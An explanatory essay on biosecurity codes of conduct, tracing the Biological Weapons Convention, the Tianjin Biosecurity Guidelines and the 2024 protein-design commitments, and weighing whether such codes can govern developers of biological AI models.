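# Biosecurity codes of conduct for scientists and the developers of biological AI models

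## What a biosecurity code is and what a biological AI model does

A biosecurity code is a written statement of how people who work in the life sciences should behave so that nobody turns their work into a weapon. Scientific societies, national academies and universities write these codes. Since the early 2000s, governments have discussed them in meetings of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the treaty that bans biological and toxin weapons. A biological AI model is trained on biological data, mostly protein and genome sequences, to predict how a biological molecule will behave or to design a new one.

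The older codes were written for people who handle microbes at a laboratory bench. Many developers of biological AI models work only at a computer, and some trained as computer scientists and have never handled a microbe. Biosecurity specialists disagree about whether codes can reach these developers and how much good that would do.

### The Convention and its gap

The Convention came into force on 26 March 1975. *Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), reports 189 States Parties, the countries bound by the Convention. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned only the use of biological weapons. The Convention also bans the steps that come before use. Under Article I, which UNODA quotes, states undertake "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" such weapons.

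Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention bans any microbe or toxin of a type or in a quantity that medical, protective or other peaceful work cannot justify. It does not list forbidden germs, so the same culture of anthrax bacteria may be lawful in a vaccine laboratory and unlawful somewhere else. Because the ban depends on purpose, and nobody needs a code to know that building a germ weapon is wrong, the debate over codes is mostly about dual-use research, meaning research done for good ends whose results could also cause harm.

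The Convention places its duties on governments. Article IV requires each State Party to take any national measures needed to prohibit and prevent the banned activities on its territory, so the treaty applies to scientists only through whatever laws their government has passed. It gives a biologist no advice on whether to publish a worrying result. Its drafters were not trying to guide individuals, and its text does not explicitly address research, as the sociologist Brian Rappert (2004) points out in *Towards a Life Sciences Code*.

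The BWC also has no equivalent of the standing organisation whose inspectors check compliance with the chemical weapons treaty. A state that suspects another of cheating can consult that state or ask the UN Security Council to investigate. In 2006 the BWC Sixth Review Conference, one of the roughly five-yearly meetings at which States Parties review the treaty, recorded that no state had ever requested such an investigation. Without inspectors, governments had reason to look to people working in laboratories, who would be the first to notice misuse.

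### Three kinds of code

Rappert sorts professional codes by what they are for, and the differences matter a good deal to the later argument about AI.

A code of ethics states ideals. In 1985 the American Society for Microbiology published one that obliged its members to "discourage any use of microbiology contrary to the welfare of humankind". Members could all sign that and still disagree about what it meant, including whether it ruled out research into biological weapons. The Society's president had defended continuing such research in 1970, partly because it might help to prevent disease.

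A code of conduct gives guidance on how to act. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences wrote one in 2007 at the request of the Dutch education ministry. According to *Developments in Codes of Conduct Since 2005* (2008), a survey by the Biological Weapons Convention's Implementation Support Unit, the Dutch code covers awareness of the risk, research and publication policy, accountability and oversight, communication, access, and the shipment of materials.

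A code of practice sets rules that somebody enforces, usually because they are part of a system of professional or legal regulation. Rappert's example is a proposal by Graham Pearson, a specialist on the Convention at the University of Bradford. British laboratories already had to assess the hazards of their work under health and safety law, and Pearson suggested that they also use the same assessment to check whether the work was lawful under the British acts that ban biological and chemical weapons.

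Rappert warns that an enforceable code that repeats existing law risks being redundant, while one that only states aspirations risks being irrelevant. *Coding Ethical Behaviour* (Rappert, 2003) sets out the objection that people who act ethically do not need a code without enforcement, and that scientists in a secret state programme, let alone terrorists, will ignore it. This objection has some force, since scientists and doctors worked on covert weapons programmes in Iraq, South Africa and the Soviet Union despite the Convention. Supporters reply that deterring such people was never the only aim. A code can also make well-meaning people notice a risk they had not considered, and give colleagues a standard by which to condemn someone. This reply is reasonable, but it makes a more modest case for codes, as a tool of education, and other educational tools might work as well.

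### From the anthrax letters to the 2006 Review Conference

Codes of conduct came onto the Convention's agenda as negotiations on a binding alternative were ending. For some years States Parties had been negotiating a legal instrument to strengthen the treaty, including procedures for verifying compliance. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, and the talks stopped. That autumn somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American media offices and politicians. In November President George W. Bush proposed a list of mostly national measures in response, including a code of ethical conduct for bioscientists that would have "universal recognition".

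A year later the States Parties agreed on a modest programme of annual meetings, with codes of conduct for scientists as the topic for 2005. The meetings were for discussion, not negotiation, because the United States insisted on it. Rappert thought at the time that the general enthusiasm for codes, with so little attention to their content, might mean that some people wanted them instead of other controls.

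The experts met first, in June 2005, when 82 States Parties sent delegations and, according to UNODA, 23 scientific, professional, academic and industry bodies attended as guests. Many speakers urged codes, but Arms Control Today's *BWC Meeting Tackles Codes of Conduct* reported little agreement on how to implement or enforce them. The British chairman, Ambassador John Freeman, gathered the suggestions in the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Synthesis of Considerations, Lessons, Perspectives, Recommendations, Conclusions and Proposals* (2005). It is not an agreed text, but it remains a useful guide to what people hoped for. One suggestion was that codes could extend responsibility for the Convention "to the level of the individual". Another was to have three layers of codes, with universal norms at the top, more detailed codes from scientific bodies in the middle, and operational codes for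 particular institutions at the bottom. In these discussions, "code of conduct" was the umbrella term for all of them.

Two other suggestions in Freeman's paper are directly relevant to model developers. Some participants wanted codes to bind everyone involved in scientific activity. The paper lists funders, publishers, managers and technical staff; it doesn't mention people who write software, but its wording could include them. The paper also advises promoting codes to scientists by telling them that codes may spare them stricter laws, which is the motive that critics of voluntary codes suspect.

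In December, eighty-seven States Parties met in Geneva and cut back Freeman's proposals, according to Arms Control Today's *States Agree to Pursue Bio Codes of Conduct*. They dropped a passage encouraging states to actively implement codes. Scientists were to adopt codes voluntarily, alongside national legislation. The document needed everyone's consent, and many delegations, particularly from developing countries, wanted less detail. Hu Xiaodi, the head of China's delegation, argued that countries should develop codes at the national level because they differ in their economic and scientific development and in how they manage science. The remaining principles were uncontroversial. Codes should be simple, compatible with national law, broad in scope and open to regular revision, and they should not impede discovery or peaceful cooperation, according to UN Geneva's *States Parties to Biological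 Weapons Convention Conclude Meeting* (2005).

Days before the December meeting, the InterAcademy Panel (2005), a network of national science academies, issued a statement on biosecurity built on five principles: awareness, safety and security, education and information, accountability, and oversight. Sixty-eight academies endorsed it, including those of China, Russia, the United States and Britain. The statement offered advice to "scientific communities that may wish to define a code", and endorsing it did not oblige any laboratory to have one.

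Governments formally endorsed codes of conduct at the Biological Weapons Convention's Sixth Review Conference in 2006, which Arms Control Today's *States Strengthen Biological Weapons Convention* called the first successful review since 1996. In the final document, they recognised the importance of codes and self-regulation "in raising awareness" and called on States Parties to support and encourage their development and adoption. They also urged states to pass penal legislation and confirmed that the ban in Article I applies to all new science and technology in biology and any other field relevant to the treaty. That wording is broad enough to cover AI, although the duty it describes still belongs to states.

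In 2005, it was already hard to get a code of conduct to all biologists. Chemists have a single international union that the chemical weapons organisation could work with to spread its principles, but biology, as Arms Control Today noted, has many societies and unions, each for its own field. The problem has grown since, because the developers of AI models make the audience larger and even less organised.

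### What goes into a biological AI model and what comes out

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and a genome is a very long chain of DNA. Biologists write both as strings of letters. A biological AI model trains on enormous numbers of these strings, often together with data on molecular shapes, and learns the patterns in them, much as a language model learns the patterns in text.

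Biological AI models differ in what they take as input and what they produce. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Other models estimate what a mutation will do. Generative models propose new molecules based on a partial sequence or a shape that the user wants. RFdiffusion, from a university laboratory in Seattle, designs proteins to specification, such as proteins that bind to a chosen target. Evo 2, a genome model developed under the leadership of the non-profit Arc Institute, was trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA and can generate sequences as long as a small genome. Most users of these tools are looking for medicines, vaccines or enzymes.

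*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, reports that researchers used Evo and Evo 2 to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria and not people. Sixteen of the designs worked when the researchers built them. The review also states that no published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen from start to finish, with laboratory tests to confirm it.

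Both facts deserve weight. Designing a working virus of any kind is a real change from designing single proteins. A phage is also among the simplest things that could count as a genome, and a separate group found that Evo 2's viable phages stay close to relatives already known. A dangerous human pathogen would need several further properties at once, such as the ability to spread between people and to evade immunity, and a novel sequence does not by itself supply any of them. (The absence of a published demonstration is weaker evidence than it looks, of course, since a responsible team might decline to try and an irresponsible one might decline to publish.)

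A developer can train a chatbot to refuse a harmful request because its wording reveals something of its purpose. A model of proteins or genomes mostly receives sequences and structures. Chan and colleagues explain that such a model has no representation of what the user intends, so it cannot refuse. The distinction is becoming less clear because general-purpose systems have begun to design proteins too. But it matters for codes because, with specialised models, most of the judgement has to come from people: those who choose the training data, those who decide who gets access, and those who make the molecules.

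Many people develop biological AI models. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis that counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the four years before. Their developers include large companies, university groups and non-profit institutes. The analysts examined 57 leading tools and found that 82.5 per cent had at least one open-source component. Of the tools they classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5 per cent were fully open-source. That last figure comes from a small number of tools, but it gives little sign that developers were withholding the riskier ones. The analysts also found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easily people could get it.

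In AI, openness means publishing a model's weights, the numbers set by training that largely make up the model. A developer can instead keep the weights on its own computers and let people use the model through a website, which allows it to log what they do and cut off a user's access. If it publishes them as open weights, anyone can download the model, run it privately and train it further on new data. Scientists value this because others can check and extend the work, and a poorly funded laboratory can use a model it could never have trained. But the developer cannot recall the model once it is published. Chan and colleagues observe that monitoring use, revoking access and screening outputs all require the developer to control the model, so publishing the weights ends all three. Whether to publish them may therefore be the most important decision by a developer that a code has to address.

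A sequence designed on a computer cannot infect anyone until someone has made it as DNA and got that DNA to work in a living system, which takes materials and practical skill. Most laboratories order long stretches of DNA from specialist companies. Before shipping an order, the company compares it with a database of sequences of concern and checks who the customer is, a process called synthesis screening. Screening works the same way whether the sequence came from an AI model, a textbook or a sick animal, and it does not depend on the model developer's good conduct.

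### Three positions

One group would extend the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines to model developers. These are ten voluntary principles from 2021 that institutions can use to write their own codes. A second group would let developers write their own codes, as protein design researchers began to do in March 2024 with a set of voluntary commitments. A third trusts binding rules and physical checks, especially on DNA orders, because these also apply to people who would never sign a code.

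The camps' positions are partly compatible, and a government could in principle pursue all three. They disagree about whether a voluntary text changes what people do when following it means giving something up, who has the standing to write rules for a field that combines biology and computing, and whether safeguards do more good when a model is released or when a molecule is made. Underlying these disagreements is a doubt about whether diplomacy can produce a detailed code, because States Parties decide by consensus, and in 2005 they could agree on codes only by leaving out most of the content.

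## The case for extending the Tianjin Guidelines to model developers

The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, which fill two pages of a United Nations document, do not contain the words "software" or "artificial intelligence". Some biosecurity specialists would still start from them when asking the developers of biological AI models to guard against misuse. Whether that makes sense depends on how much of the general wording applies to people who train models, and on whether the guidelines' unusually broad political backing would extend to a version for AI.

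### From a Chinese draft to an international text

In 2015 China proposed that the States Parties write a model code of conduct for biologists, and Pakistan joined the proposal. A year later the two countries submitted a draft to the Convention's Eighth Review Conference. Experts at Tianjin University had written most of it, according to the university's Center for Biosafety Research and Strategy (*CBRS experts drafted the Model Code of Conduct for Biological Scientists*, 2016).

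That draft, annexed to China and Pakistan's *Proposal for the development of a model code of conduct* (2016), was more demanding than the text it eventually led to. Its nine articles set out what bioscientists "shall" do. Scientists were to "restrain or stop" the spread of results that non-state actors might abuse or that might threaten public health. Each research organisation was to set up an independent risk-review committee and improve its system for vetting publications. (The unofficial English translation has "censorship mechanism", but the Chinese term is closer to "review".) China and Pakistan wanted the Review Conference, or a later meeting of states, to approve the code.

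In June 2018 the Chinese government and the Convention's Implementation Support Unit gathered about 100 people from more than 20 countries in Tianjin to discuss the idea. Xue, Shang and Zhang (2021) acknowledge in *Building and implementing a multi-level system of ethical code for biologists* that the participants failed to agree on the basic principles or on whom the code should address. According to Wang, Song and Zhang (2021) in *Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for codes of conduct for scientists*, the proposal got its name at the workshop when Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski, a former chair of the Convention's annual meetings, suggested naming it after the city.

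The draft progressed after a smaller group began to rework it in January 2021. The group consisted of the Tianjin centre, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in the United States, and the InterAcademy Partnership, the network of academies that had issued the 2005 statement on biosecurity under its earlier name. China's foreign ministry and the US State Department both supported the work, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *International Guidelines for Biosecurity Ethics* lists the State Department as the sponsor of the American part. Besides the Chinese and Pakistani proposal, the drafters drew on the 2005 statement and The Hague Ethical Guidelines, a similar text for chemists.

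The three organisations held online workshops on 8 April and 26 May 2021. On 7 July the six members of the InterAcademy Partnership's steering committee signed its *Certificate of Endorsement* (2021). The Partnership's *IAP endorses Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines* reports that a committee that vets the network's public statements had first reviewed the text.

Accounts of who took part differ. For the April workshop, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Developing Ethical Standards for Life Science Researchers* (2023) reports 21 biologists and experts on research governance from 15 countries on five continents. The centre's project page lists 15 countries on four continents, and Wang and colleagues count 16 countries on four. The InterAcademy Partnership, in an appeal written before the 2022 Review Conference, refers to feedback from more than 20 countries on six continents. Amber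 Wang's newspaper report, *China proposes global code of conduct on biosecurity*, also gives a figure of more than 20 countries and mentions dozens of rounds of discussion. The higher figures may include people the drafters consulted outside the workshops. By any count the workshops were small, with about 20 outside experts, and none of these accounts mentions a developer of AI models among them.

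The final text is less strict than the 2016 draft. The drafters changed "shall" to "should". They replaced the duty to restrain or stop the spread of dangerous results with a recommendation that scientists and journals "strike a balance" between benefit and harm. Institutions should have "appropriate mechanisms and processes" instead of an independent risk committee. The drafters also added a principle on education and training, and called the result guidelines instead of a code.

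The dropped provisions would have been among the most useful to model developers. A rule against spreading results that terrorists could abuse and a committee to review publications both bear directly on whether to release a model's weights. The drafting accounts contain no explanation for the change. A reasonable guess is that a group drawn from so many countries found the milder wording easier to accept, and that an order to stop publishing would have been out of place in a voluntary text.

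### Five researchers and a genome model

An invented example can test the wording. Five researchers at universities in two countries are training a genome model on public data and plan to release its weights for other laboratories to use. Two are computational biologists, and the other three trained as computer scientists and have never worked at a laboratory bench. None of them wishes anyone harm. A colleague sends them the Guidelines in the version annexed to *The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists* (2022), a working paper that China and Pakistan submitted to the Convention's preparatory committee with Brazil as co-sponsor.

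They would probably first ask whether the document covers them. A footnote defines "scientists" as practitioners "engaged in work that includes biological science", and extends the group to people who fund, teach, plan, manage, disseminate or oversee such work. The two biologists clearly qualify. The three computer scientists most likely do too, because the definition depends on the work rather than the person's degree, and training a model on genomes is work that includes biological science. By the same reasoning, a stranger who later downloads the model and trains it further on new sequences would qualify.

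The definition fits some contributors less clearly. An engineer may have written general training software that the team uses, and a company may run the website where the team will post its weights. Both contribute to the release, but it would be a stretch to call either a practitioner of biological science. A larger, practical difficulty is that a computer scientist who receives a document about "bioscience research" addressed to "scientists" may assume it is for somebody else and never reach the footnote.

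### What the ten principles would ask of them

Three of the principles would change little for the team. Under principle 1 they should respect human life, use the biosciences for peaceful purposes and guard against malicious misuse, "including harm to the environment". The reference to the environment means they should consider diseases of crops and animals as well as of people. Principle 4, on the welfare of research participants, mainly concerns experiments, but it would matter if the public data included human genomes, whose donors may have agreed to medical research without imagining that anyone would train a model on their data.

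Under Principle 2, the five should know and observe domestic laws, international instruments and norms "relating to biological research". For them, the domestic laws are those of two countries. If one country restricts the release of certain models and the other does not, the principle gives them no way to decide which country's law to follow. A law on AI also might not count as a law on biological research. The principle encourages scientists to help develop legislation, which the team could do by telling officials what a workable rule on releasing models would look like.

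The wording of principle 3 is harder to apply to models. It states that scientists should be aware that biology has many applications, including weapons, and that measures should be taken to prevent the misuse of "biological products, data, expertise, or equipment". A trained model fits none of these categories neatly. Its weights could be called data, since they are a file of numbers, or the model could be called a product. But the phrase most naturally suggests cultures, sequence records, know-how and fermenters, so a developer who wanted to avoid the principle could plausibly argue that it does not cover models. The sentence also does not specify who should take the measures.

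Principle 8 is some help with this. It is mostly about explaining science to the public, and under it the five should describe honestly what their model can do and where it fails. But it ends with a call to work together to prevent misuse of "biological knowledge, tools, and technologies". A genome model is a biological tool, so the Guidelines as a whole do cover models. The gap in principle 3 looks like an accident of drafting, and it would be easy to repair. INHR, a non-governmental organisation in Geneva, extends the usual definition of biosecurity to "model weights, or AI tools that could materially assist misuse" in the glossary of its *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025). The Tianjin and Johns Hopkins centres that drafted the Guidelines both endorsed those recommendations.

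The team would get the most practical use from principle 5. Under it, they should identify and manage risks as they pursue benefits, and consider biosecurity "at all stages of scientific research". For a model, those stages are data selection, training, testing, release and whatever happens afterwards. A team that took this seriously would start discussing misuse before training began, when it is still easy to leave out a set of genomes. By the week before publication, the team would be reluctant to start again. The principle also calls for scientists and their institutions to set up oversight and operational rules, but it doesn't set out any itself.

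Under principle 6, scientists should receive regular ethical training, and staff at all levels should learn the relevant laws and norms. This would be new to the three computer scientists, and perhaps to their department. The principle recommends drawing on experts from several fields, "including social and human sciences". A version for AI would need to add computer science to that list and have computer scientists teach as well as learn, because a biosecurity trainer who doesn't know how further training can change a published model will give poor advice about it.

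Principle 7 bears on the most important decision, but it fits model developers poorly. Under it, scientists and scientific journals should balance benefit against harm "when disseminating research findings". Model weights are a working tool rather than a finding that readers learn from a paper, and the team can post them without an editor or reviewer ever seeing them. Suppose the five write a careful paper that leaves out every worrying result, and put the full model online the same day. They could say that they had followed the principle for their findings, although anyone who downloads the model can reproduce the missing results. Unlike a paper, published weights cannot be corrected or retracted later.

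The idea of balance also gives less guidance than it seems to, because two people can both weigh benefits against harms and still disagree. One member of the team could argue that open weights help a poorly funded vaccine laboratory today, while the harm is speculative. Another could reply that the harm might be enormous and irreversible. Principle 10, which encourages international cooperation and the sharing of best practices, would tend to favour release. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, has instead proposed managed access, in which only validated users could use models that add to biosecurity risk. But principle 10 contains no preference for one form of sharing over another.

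Principle 9 moves the duty from individuals to institutions. Research, funding and regulatory bodies should ensure that nobody uses their "expertise, equipment, and facilities" for harmful purposes, and should have ways to monitor and reduce risks in research and its dissemination. Universities and funders therefore share the responsibility. Many universities might refer a genome model to their biosafety committee, but a committee set up to inspect laboratories may have no member who can judge one. The principle probably doesn't cover cloud companies that rent out computers or websites that host weights, because they are not obviously scientific institutions.

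The closing paragraph of the Tianjin Guidelines states that they focus on preventing intentional misuse, although preventing unintentional harm is "equally important and closely intertwined". This focus follows the Convention's ban, which is also defined by purpose. NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) argues that the ban therefore covers a pathogen designed by AI as it would any other. Rules based on purpose don't go out of date each time a new method appears.

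Purpose is the hardest thing for a developer to see, though, because even a developer with good intentions knows nothing about the intentions of a person who will download the weights two years from now. The focus on intent also doesn't cover a well-meaning laboratory that trusts a wrong prediction and makes something more harmful than it expected. The recommendations that INHR published treat misleading model outputs as a biosafety issue, and a version of the Guidelines for developers would probably need to do the same.

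### Which data, which tests, and who may say no

After reading all this, the team know that they should not help anyone make a weapon, and that they should obey the law, think about misuse from the start, get some training and involve their universities. This is useful, because the three computer scientists had never considered the matter and now know that they have a responsibility. But they still have to decide what to do in practice.

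The five must choose their training data. Public databases hold the genomes of viruses that infect people. One of the biologists wants to leave these out so that the model will be worse at writing or altering them. Her colleague objects that the model would then also be worse at predicting how such a virus will evolve, which is what vaccine designers want to know. They must also decide whether to exclude only the most dangerous human viruses, all human viruses, or also the viruses of farm animals and their close wild relatives. Under the Guidelines the five should think about this, but they could leave out everything or nothing and still claim to have done so.

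Developers must also decide what to test. They could check whether the model can plausibly complete a partial viral genome or rank mutations by their effect. Since the weights will be public, they should also check how easily someone could restore a missing ability by training the model on the genomes the developers left out. Testing only the released model would reveal little about this. They also need a standard for deciding when a result is a reason to hold the model back. It is not clear, for example, whether doing slightly better than an older public tool at a worrying task is such a reason.

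Testing can itself create danger, because the surest way to learn whether a designed virus works is to make it. INHR recommends that governments take precautions against laboratory tests that could produce dangerous constructs and develop safe substitute experiments where necessary. A careful team could reach the same conclusion from the Guidelines' general duty to manage risk, but a careless one could as easily read that duty as encouragement to run the experiment.

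Finally, someone needs the authority to stop a release. Suppose one university's committee objects to the release and the other's approves it. The researchers at the second university have a complete copy of the weights and could post them immediately. In a collaboration like this, the most permissive partner in effect decides for everyone, unless the partners have agreed beforehand that an objection from any of them will stop the release. Principle 9 places duties on both institutions but does not resolve this conflict. The independent committee in the 2016 draft would have helped within each university, but not between them.

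### Why supporters would start from this text

Supporters still have a good case despite all of these gaps, partly because the text already exists. The first draft went to the States Parties in 2016, and nearly five years passed before the academies endorsed a version of it. Anyone starting a new international code for biological AI models would have to find authors, persuade scientists from many countries that the process is fair, and argue again over matters such as peaceful purposes, on which there is little disagreement. Starting from the Guidelines would let them spend their time on data, tests and model weights.

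The backing is also hard to reproduce. The Guidelines came out of cooperation between Chinese and American institutions when relations between the two countries were poor. In April 2021, the month of the first workshop, the State Department reported concerns about toxin research at Chinese military medical institutions. In September, it told Arms Control Today that the academies' endorsement was "an excellent first step", as Bugos (2021) reports in *China, Pakistan Press BWC on New Guidelines*. However, it did not comment on China's presentation of the Guidelines at a meeting of the Convention, and its praise was for an endorsement by scientists, which is easier to obtain than one by governments.

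Support has continued since then, though it comes more from specialists than from governments. The *Co-Chairs' Summary* (2025) of a regional workshop endorses the Guidelines "as a practical model". The organisations behind the 2025 recommendations to governments include some from China, the United States, Russia and India. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Biosecurity Working Group* has members from China, Russia, Pakistan and the United States. This breadth is an advantage because people are developing the technology in dozens of countries, and even a well-written code from one country's laboratories would still have to gain such support.

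Another argument for extending the guidelines is that the law does not reach everyone. Wang and colleagues argue that as biotechnology spreads, states can no longer control it through law enforcement alone. Xue and colleagues add that law tends to lag behind research and that courts struggle to establish what caused a harm when the risks are poorly understood. These problems apply well to released model weights. Someone might misuse the five researchers' model years later in a third country, and it would be very hard to prove that the model had made the difference.

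A voluntary text can gain some force when others adopt it. Under the Guidelines' preamble, scientists, institutions and governments may build elements of the text into their own practices, protocols and regulations. A university could make a biosecurity review part of its research policy. A funder could make the review a condition of a grant, and a team that ignored it might lose its funding. Neither step requires a new law, so both could be taken in countries whose parliaments have never debated AI.

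The weak point in this argument is how the Guidelines are distributed. The InterAcademy Partnership has more than 140 member academies of science, medicine and engineering, and the International Union of Biochemistry and Molecular Biology has passed the Guidelines on to its members. These are good ways to reach the two biologists in the example, but the three computer scientists belong to other societies, read other journals and go to other conferences. The engineering academies might reach them, but supporters have so far put most of their effort into life scientists. To reach model developers as widely, supporters would need to recruit AI conferences and computer science departments.

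Supporters also point out that the drafters expected others to adapt the text. In their 2022 working paper, China and Pakistan encourage everyone concerned to adopt the Guidelines voluntarily, "adapting them as appropriate for their own situation". A version for model developers would therefore need no permission from the States Parties. In 2021, the drafters took about six months to turn an existing draft into an endorsed text, working outside the Convention's consensus rule. A similar group that also included model developers could presumably write an AI supplement as quickly.

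### What people have proposed so far

The most direct proposal comes from the biosecurity specialist Cassidy Nelson in *Panelists' Recommendations* (2026), a collection from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). Nelson calls the Guidelines excellent but says they are heavily oriented towards scientists in wet laboratories, while computer scientists and AI engineers without biosecurity training are now a major source of risk. She recommends adding "professionals in artificial intelligence and computational biology" to a passage on voluntary codes in a text before the Convention's Working Group, which is preparing recommendations for strengthening the treaty. She also wants governments to encourage their AI sectors to adopt codes analogous to the Guidelines for training and releasing large biological models.

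Nelson wants analogous codes modelled on the Guidelines, which could themselves stay as they are. She also addresses the pressure for open release. Under Article X of the Convention, on peaceful cooperation, states exchange equipment, materials and information. Nelson suggests counting cloud computing and secure access to models as such assistance, so that poorer countries can benefit without anyone publishing sensitive weights. In the five researchers' case, a laboratory abroad could use the genome model through a website free of charge. It would depend on the team's willingness to keep the service running, which is one reason some scientists will prefer their own copy.

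Another panellist, Geoffrey Otim, would go further. He proposes a safety framework aligned with the Convention that includes guidelines on developers' responsibilities, levels of access matched to risk, and expectations about audits. It would also include help for countries in the Global South. Such a framework would answer more of the team's questions than a code based on the Guidelines, but it would need agreement among states, which supporters of a voluntary adaptation hope to avoid.

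The 2025 recommendations from INHR treat the Guidelines only as a precedent. They propose that governments involve AI and biotechnology companies in discussing national measures, "including codes of conduct", and a footnote describes the Guidelines as a useful example of how to prevent misuse without hindering beneficial research. They also cover safety evaluations, screening of DNA orders and possible limits on publishing some models' weights, and suggest that governments consider mandates where competition between companies prevents voluntary good practice. The Tianjin and Johns Hopkins centres, which have the best claim to speak for the Guidelines, have therefore put their names to a programme in which a code is one measure among many.

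Other organisations have supported the Guidelines without connecting them to AI. The *APP3 Statement on the Importance of Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024), from a biosafety working group of the Global Health Security Agenda, a partnership of nearly 70 countries, supports the Guidelines as they stand and separately calls for safeguards on AI models. The Global Young Academy's *Biosecurity workshop at GYA Annual General Meeting to unveil interactive video series* (2024) announced videos, a social media toolkit and a workshop to promote the Guidelines. The announcement was addressed to life scientists and did not mention AI.

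Even the academies that endorsed the Guidelines have drawn on other sources when discussing AI. The InterAcademy Partnership's *Exploring possible impact of AI on Biosecurity and International Cooperation* (2024) records a meeting in Trieste at which 38 participants from 32 countries rehearsed how a scientific advisory body for the Convention might work. They listed codes of conduct for AI as a possible later topic, with UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI and the AI Alliance as examples. They stressed fair access, transparency and models whose workings people can explain. These aims are worthwhile, but they differ from preventing misuse, and greater openness can make misuse easier.

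In the *CACDA-NTI Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity*, issued by a Chinese arms control association and NTI, Chinese and American specialists call for technical guardrails on AI in biology, mandatory screening of DNA orders and joint standards for overseeing dual-use research. They mention neither the Guidelines nor codes of conduct. This does not mean they reject them, since a short list of priorities leaves out many things, but it does show that cooperation between the two countries on AI and biology can go ahead without the Guidelines.

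Supporters of the extension have described a version of the ten principles for model developers, but nobody appears to have published one. No such text was found from Tianjin University, the InterAcademy Partnership or the Global Young Academy, although an unpublished draft, or one in Chinese, may exist.

### The template and what would have to go into it

Critics can say that the Guidelines are too general to guide anyone, and the five researchers' experience supports this. Supporters answer that the text is a template and was never meant to tell a particular team which genomes to leave out. This is a fair defence of the Guidelines but a less complete argument for extending them, because somebody still has to write the specific rules, and the quality of the result will depend almost entirely on that work.

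The clauses below give an idea of what it would involve. They are illustrations only, and no organisation has proposed them.

> This code applies to anyone who trains, adapts or publishes a biological AI model, whatever their profession. Before training, developers write down which genomes of human, animal and plant pathogens they will use, and why. Before release, they test what the model can do with the pathogens they left out, then train a copy on those genomes and test that too. They do not make a dangerous organism to test a model. Developers treat the publication of weights as permanent, so a reviewer with biosecurity expertise and no stake in the project sees the test results beforehand. If the reviewer or any partner institution objects, nobody publishes the weights until the partners have resolved the objection.

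With these clauses, the five would know that the code applies to all of them. They would have a written record of their choice of data, which a later reviewer could question. The researchers at the permissive university would know that they may not post the weights on their own. Anyone could check whether the team had complied, which is hardly possible with an instruction to strike a balance.

Each clause also creates a problem that the general text avoids. The second round of tests takes computing time that a small academic team may not have. It also produces a more dangerous copy of the model, which somebody must then guard or delete. The clause on tests contains no threshold, so two honest teams could get the same result and reach opposite decisions. The clause on release could let the most cautious partner, such as a single university, block a useful model for a year while a group elsewhere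 published something similar. A time limit or an appeal would help, but the code would then need a body to hear appeals, and small teams would have to find a qualified reviewer willing to do the work.

Developers could reasonably disagree about all of this, and the academies' support for the Guidelines would not settle the argument. The academies endorsed a statement that scientists should balance benefits and harms, and some might have refused to endorse a rule that lets one university stop another from publishing. The more fully a developers' version answers the team's actual questions, the less it can rely on the 2021 endorsements.

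This weakens the argument from political backing but doesn't defeat it. An established name could still persuade people to meet and spare them a dispute over basic principles. They would then need to know how much capability a genome model loses when its developers exclude certain viruses from the training data, how much it would cost someone to restore that knowledge, and which tests a team of five could afford. The people who build the models are the most likely to know, but few of them have been involved in the Guidelines so far.

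## The case for a code written by model developers themselves

On 25 October 2023, developers of AI models for proteins met in Seattle to discuss how to keep others from misusing their work. The Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington, whose researchers had built RFdiffusion, hosted the meeting. Funders, companies, biosecurity specialists and the White House science office also attended. In the institute's *Results from our summit on responsible AI*, the organisers promised that voluntary guidelines for researchers would follow.

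Ian Haydon, head of communications at the Institute for Protein Design, told GeekWire (2024) that the "explicit model" for the institute's Seattle meeting was the 1975 Asilomar conference in California, where scientists drew up rules for working safely with recombinant DNA. The resulting code, which individual researchers sign publicly, covers software, model weights and DNA orders, none of which the Tianjin Guidelines mention by name.

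### The authors and the signatories

*Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI for Protein Design* (Carter, Curtis, Emerson and colleagues, 2024) sets out some shared values followed by ten commitments. Only two of the ten people who drafted it, Jeffrey Gray and Alexander Rives, are on the list of signatories, which is reserved for people who develop AI models for protein design. The others included an ethicist, staff from two funding bodies, and Haydon. The code is more accurately described as written with developers than by them alone, although developers also shaped it through the discussions in Seattle and afterwards.

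The organisers launched the commitments on 8 March 2024 at Winter RosettaCon, a conference on biomolecular engineering in Boston. Cosmic Log's *Scientists back AI principles for biomolecular design* (2024) gave a figure of more than 90 signatories that day, and GeekWire soon raised it to more than 100. A week later, Rosetta Commons' *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools* (2024) gave a total of 154 from 28 countries. That total may be too high, because one of the signatories it names, the AI scientist Yann LeCun, is on a separate list of supporters that anyone could join. The official list had 186 signatories on 24 April 2025, so most of them joined early and growth then slowed. (A figure of more than 250, which Cherian and Hebbeler, in *Responsibly unleashing artificial intelligence in pandemic preparedness*, give, includes supporters.)

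Most signatories are senior. The Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science* describes them as scientists who lead research teams. Judging by their addresses, 105 people on the April 2025 list work at least partly in the United States, 16 in Britain and six in China. The rest are mainly in Europe, Canada, Australia and East Asia. The list covers 23 countries, with nobody in Africa, India or Russia. Just under a quarter of the signatories list a company affiliation.

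### What a signatory promises

Carter and colleagues follow each commitment with possible ways of carrying it out, and add that signatories should act "in ways that are appropriate for them". This gives signatories a lot of discretion. The most specific duties are often in the suggestions, so a signatory can decline one without clearly breaking a promise.

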